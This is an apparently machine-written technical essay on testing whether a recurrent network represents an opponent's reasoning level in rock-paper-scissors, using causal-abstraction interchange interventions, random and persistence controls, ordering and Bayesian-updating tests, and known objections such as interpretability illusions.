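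Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm returns 6. If the researcher replaces its intermediate sum with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6, it returns 9 + 3, or 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the part of the network's hidden state thought to match the intermediate sum. If the network also returns 12, and agrees with the algorithm for every other pair of inputs, that part plays the role of the intermediate sum. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. Few real networks match exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network returns the output the algorithm predicts.

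A variable is often spread over many units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers this case with distributed interventions, which translate the hidden state into new coordinates, swap some of them and translate back. If a rotation Q does the translation and D selects the coordinates that hold the level, the new state is

$$h' = Q^{\top}\bigl((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr)$$

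The base run is the game in which the network makes its prediction, and the source run supplies the new level. The researcher can learn Q from examples of swaps and the outputs they should produce.

The method works on recurrent networks. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs and GRUs to read up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. For the LSTMs, they joined the hidden state and cell state into one list before swapping. Correlation with individual units was a poor guide to what the network used. In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 40 percent of the time. Swapping along one learned direction in an LSTM of that size succeeded 83 percent of the time.

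In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm to test has three variables: the participant's favourite move, the bot's favourite move and the bot's level. As in the table of moves for each level, level 0 repeats the bot's favourite, level 1 beats the participant's favourite, and level 2 plays the move two steps on from the bot's favourite. Suppose the bot's favourite is move 1 and the researcher replaces level 1 with level 2.

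| Participant's favourite | Last round for the participant | Prediction at level 1 | Prediction after the swap to level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tie | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Win | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Loss | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the prediction must change from 2 to 3. In the second, the participant's favourite is one above the bot's, so both levels predict 3 and the swap must change nothing. In the third, the prediction must change from 1 to 3. If the swap just pushed every prediction one move further round the circle, it would give the right prediction in the first row but wrongly give 1 in the second and 2 in the third.

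The two games should have different favourites. Otherwise, the test could not show whether the swapped coordinates carry the source game's level or its predicted throw. If the bot's favourite in the source game is 2, the prediction there is 1. A swap that copies the prediction would give 1 in every row of the table, while a swap that copies only the level would give 3.

Each of the three levels can be replaced with either of the other two, and the last round has three possible results, so there are 18 kinds of swap. The prediction should change in 14 of them and stay the same in the other four. A swap with no effect would score 22 percent, and one that copies the source game's prediction would score about 33 percent if the favourites are unrelated. The accuracy for levels should be far above both. It should also be high in the four cases where the prediction should stay the same, because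 a disruptive intervention would fail there.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) shows why a test should check for the predicted output, not just any change. In a model that handles both images and text, the study replaced an intermediate state with one from another run. Thirteen answers changed, but none of the 384 swaps produced the answer the proposed algorithm required. Counting every change as a success would have suggested that the model used the state as proposed.

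### Random swaps and later rounds

A random control should swap the same number of directions as the main swap, chosen from those in which the hidden state normally varies, as with the suggested control for the subspace reset in matching pennies. It should also use the same source game, so that both swaps are scored against the same target prediction. Success rates against different targets can't be compared directly, as *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* notes about its own controls. A second control swaps the level coordinates between two games with the same level but different favourites, which should leave the prediction unchanged.

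If the network stores the level as a lasting belief, the effect should also persist for a few rounds. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested for this kind of persistence in a recurrent network that predicts the paths of two colliding objects. They changed its 192-number state once, along four learned directions, to give one object a different velocity. The network then ran for 12 steps without new observations, and its predictions followed the path that the new velocity implied. Random changes and changes meant for another target did not have this effect. When they tried to change an object's position instead, the method failed its controls.

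In rock-paper-scissors the game has to continue, and the bot's next throws might contradict the swapped level. The researcher can avoid this by having the participant win the last round before the swap and the first few rounds after it. Levels 1 and 2 then predict the same throw, so the bot's throws fit both levels equally well. The participant then ties a round. Levels 1 and 2 now predict different throws, and the network should still predict the throw for level 2.

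A swapped level can fade even if the network uses it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that trained recurrent agents in mazes and video games settled into repeating cycles of hidden states and soon returned to them after a disturbance. An LSTM trained on eight-round windows may also forget an opponent's level within a few rounds. The test should therefore compare the swap with a game in which the bot really played at level 2, followed by the same uninformative rounds, and the swapped level should last as long as the real one.

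### Whether the levels are in order

A network could pass all these tests by using three unordered labels. Permuting the level labels, as Stepanik suggests, can't reveal this with an ordinary classifier, because exchanging two labels only exchanges two of its outputs. It can with a regression, which treats the level as a number:

$$\hat{k} = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose one number in the hidden state equals the opponent's level, which is 0, 1 or 2. The regression then fits the levels perfectly, with an R² of 1. If we swap the labels of levels 1 and 2, the best straight line has an R² of only 0.25.

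With 50 hidden units, though, the regression has too much freedom. If the average states for the three levels form a triangle, then for any order of the levels, some direction puts them in that order. In general, a weighted sum of 50 numbers plus a constant can fit any numbering of up to 51 average states, unless those states lie in a space with fewer dimensions. So besides fitting well, the regression should predict a level it was not fitted on.

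In rock-paper-scissors, levels 0 to 5 can all be told apart over enough rounds. A researcher could therefore train a new LSTM on bots at all six levels, fit the regression on games at levels 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and check whether it places the level-2 games near 2. Repeating this with the levels renumbered would provide a baseline. Six levels can be ordered in 360 ways, counting an order and its reverse as one, compared with three ways for three levels.

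The network might still not need to learn the order. Predicting the bot's move only requires whose favourite the reasoning starts from and whether the move is zero, one or two steps further on. A network could store these two facts separately, with one number for the starting player and a triangle of states for the steps, and predict all six bots without representing anything like depth of reasoning. A regression on the true levels would then have an R² of at most 0.31, while the order 0, 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 would fit perfectly.

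Games with more moves can distinguish more levels. If each of n moves beats only the one before it, and n is odd, the pattern of moves repeats every 2n levels, so five moves distinguish ten levels. But a higher level still means moving further round the circle, at least for the first few levels, so an ordered code might represent that distance rather than the level. The ring game by Zhang and Sarkar would separate level from distance better, because the numbers chosen at successive levels rise and fall.

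Interventions can also test whether the levels are ordered. If they lie at equal steps along a line, adding the change from the average level-1 state to the average level-2 state should turn a level-0 state into a level-1 state. When both favourites are 1, this should move the prediction from 1 to 2. If the levels formed a triangle, the resulting state would not be near any of them.

In the counting networks of Grant and colleagues, swaps between similar counts succeeded more often than swaps between very different ones, as one would expect of an ordered variable on a continuous scale. But large counts were also rarer in the training data, so part of the effect may come from the networks having had less practice with them. The test for levels of reasoning should avoid this problem by making each level equally common in training.

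### Whether the network updates like a Bayesian

We can't tell from the LSTM's quick recovery after a change of level whether it updates in a Bayesian way. A better test would use situations in which observers disagree even though they all recover quickly.

Uninformative rounds provide one. Suppose the bot has played at level 2 for a long time, making throws that level 1 did not predict, and the participant then wins a series of rounds. These rounds are uninformative because levels 1 and 2 keep predicting the same throw. As before, the bot makes its level's predicted throw 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time. The table shows the probability assigned to level 1 by four observers that consider only levels 1 and 2.

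| Observer | Before the uninformative rounds | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fixed level | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Allows a 2% chance of switching each round | 0.1% | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Remembers only the last eight rounds | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps 80% of its log odds each round | Almost 0 | 0.3% | 8% | 27% |

The first two follow Bayes' rule exactly for the opponents they assume. The fourth gives older evidence less weight, as an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.8 might. The fourth would be hard to distinguish from the second after eight rounds, but not after four.

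This test uses the network's own output, so it doesn't need a probe. If the participant ties the last of these rounds, levels 1 and 2 predict different throws in the next one, and the output shows how the network divides its prediction between them. With Stepanik's curves, by contrast, the classifiers might have done some of the inference.

Training an LSTM only on eight-round windows with fixed levels would not teach it to match the switching observer. The researcher could therefore train new LSTMs on longer games, with a different switching rate for each network. After four uninformative rounds, the ideal observer gives level 1 a probability of 30 percent at a switching rate of 10 percent, and 8 percent at a rate of 2 percent. If the networks trained at these two rates differed by a similar amount, they would have learned how often opponents switch, as Genewein and colleagues' networks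 did with changing coins.

An intervention could test the updating more directly. The researcher sets the encoded probability of level 2 to 50 percent in one run and 1 percent in another, then gives both runs the same throw, which fits level 2 but not level 1. The throw multiplies the odds of level 2 by 18, so a Bayesian who assumes the opponent's level is fixed should end at about 95 percent in the first run and 15 percent in the second. If the network ended at about the same probability in both, it would be reacting to the latest throw without combining it with the earlier probability.

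### Objections to interventions

Changing a hidden state can produce one that never occurs in a real game. In their work on unnatural states, Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes to a hidden state reversed a decision. In one of the two cases they tried, the reversal depended on activating a unit that no natural state activates. A change can also seem harmless in one context but alter the output in another. They recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. They also trained swaps between hidden states, using a penalty to keep the altered states close to natural states with the intended values. In an artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent.

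Newer work checks for such states routinely. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, measures how far an altered state a lies from the average natural state μ, taking into account how much states normally vary in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the natural states. The library flags states with D above 2 and then checks whether they have a large effect on the output. That threshold would be too low for an LSTM with 50 hidden units. If its natural states were normally distributed, their typical distance would be about 7, the square root of 50, so the library would flag nearly all of them. The researcher should instead set the threshold from the distances of natural states in held-out games.

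The interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) kept the language model's states within their natural range of variation. The same interventions one position later in the text moved the states about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so distance from natural states can't explain the result. In the LSTM, a random swap matched for distance would provide the same check. Besides the pairs of games with different favourites, the test could include pairs with the same last two or three rounds but different levels, which would also keep the swapped states more natural.

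A swap can even produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose that a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is −1 at level 1 and 1 at level 2, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 in every real game, but setting it to 1 would make the network predict the level-2 throw. A search for a direction that changes the prediction might find

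$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

Swapping along v from a level-2 game, with state (1, 0), into a level-1 game, with state (−1, 0), gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

The prediction changes to the level-2 throw, even though the network doesn't normally use either number to choose between levels. This happens because the first number correlates with the level and the second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, changes the prediction. They found directions like this in real language models, but they also found one that passed further checks of its role in the network's computation, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

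In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that some good explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute matters less for the rock-paper-scissors test, because the researcher can check for dormant directions. In the example, the second number never varies in real games, so a swap restricted to directions in which natural states vary can change only the first number, and the prediction stays the same.

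An LSTM's hidden state also has less room for information that the network never uses. The current prediction depends only on the differences between three scores, so 48 of the hidden state's 50 dimensions need not affect it. But the whole hidden state also feeds into the next round's three gates and candidate cell values, through 200 weighted sums. A change in any direction would normally alter those sums, though the effect might be very weak. This is another reason to follow a swap over several rounds.

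A successful swap is weak evidence that the network uses levels if the translation between hidden states and variables is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can take any form, under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. Complicated nonlinear translations produced the predicted output in over 80 percent of swaps on a small network with random weights, and in all swaps on untrained language models that could not do the task.

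Their proof doesn't show that such a translation would work on new inputs. A researcher could therefore learn the level coordinates from games with some combinations of favourites and test the swaps on games with others. Repeating the procedure on an untrained LSTM would show how much accuracy the translation can produce on its own. A rotation is more restricted than a general linear translation, and much more restricted than a nonlinear one. In Grant and colleagues' counting networks, linear translations that could stretch the space as well as rotate it reached over 95 percent accuracy for two algorithms, one that counts up and then down and another that keeps two separate counts. These results could not show which algorithm the networks used, because the first algorithm's count is the difference between the second's two counts.

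The LSTM might use an algorithm that stores the bot's next throw instead of its level. To rule this out, the researcher could learn a separate rotation for each algorithm and compare them on new games whose favourites differ between the base and source runs. If the network uses levels, swaps made with the level rotation should have the results that the level algorithm predicts, including when the throw should stay the same.
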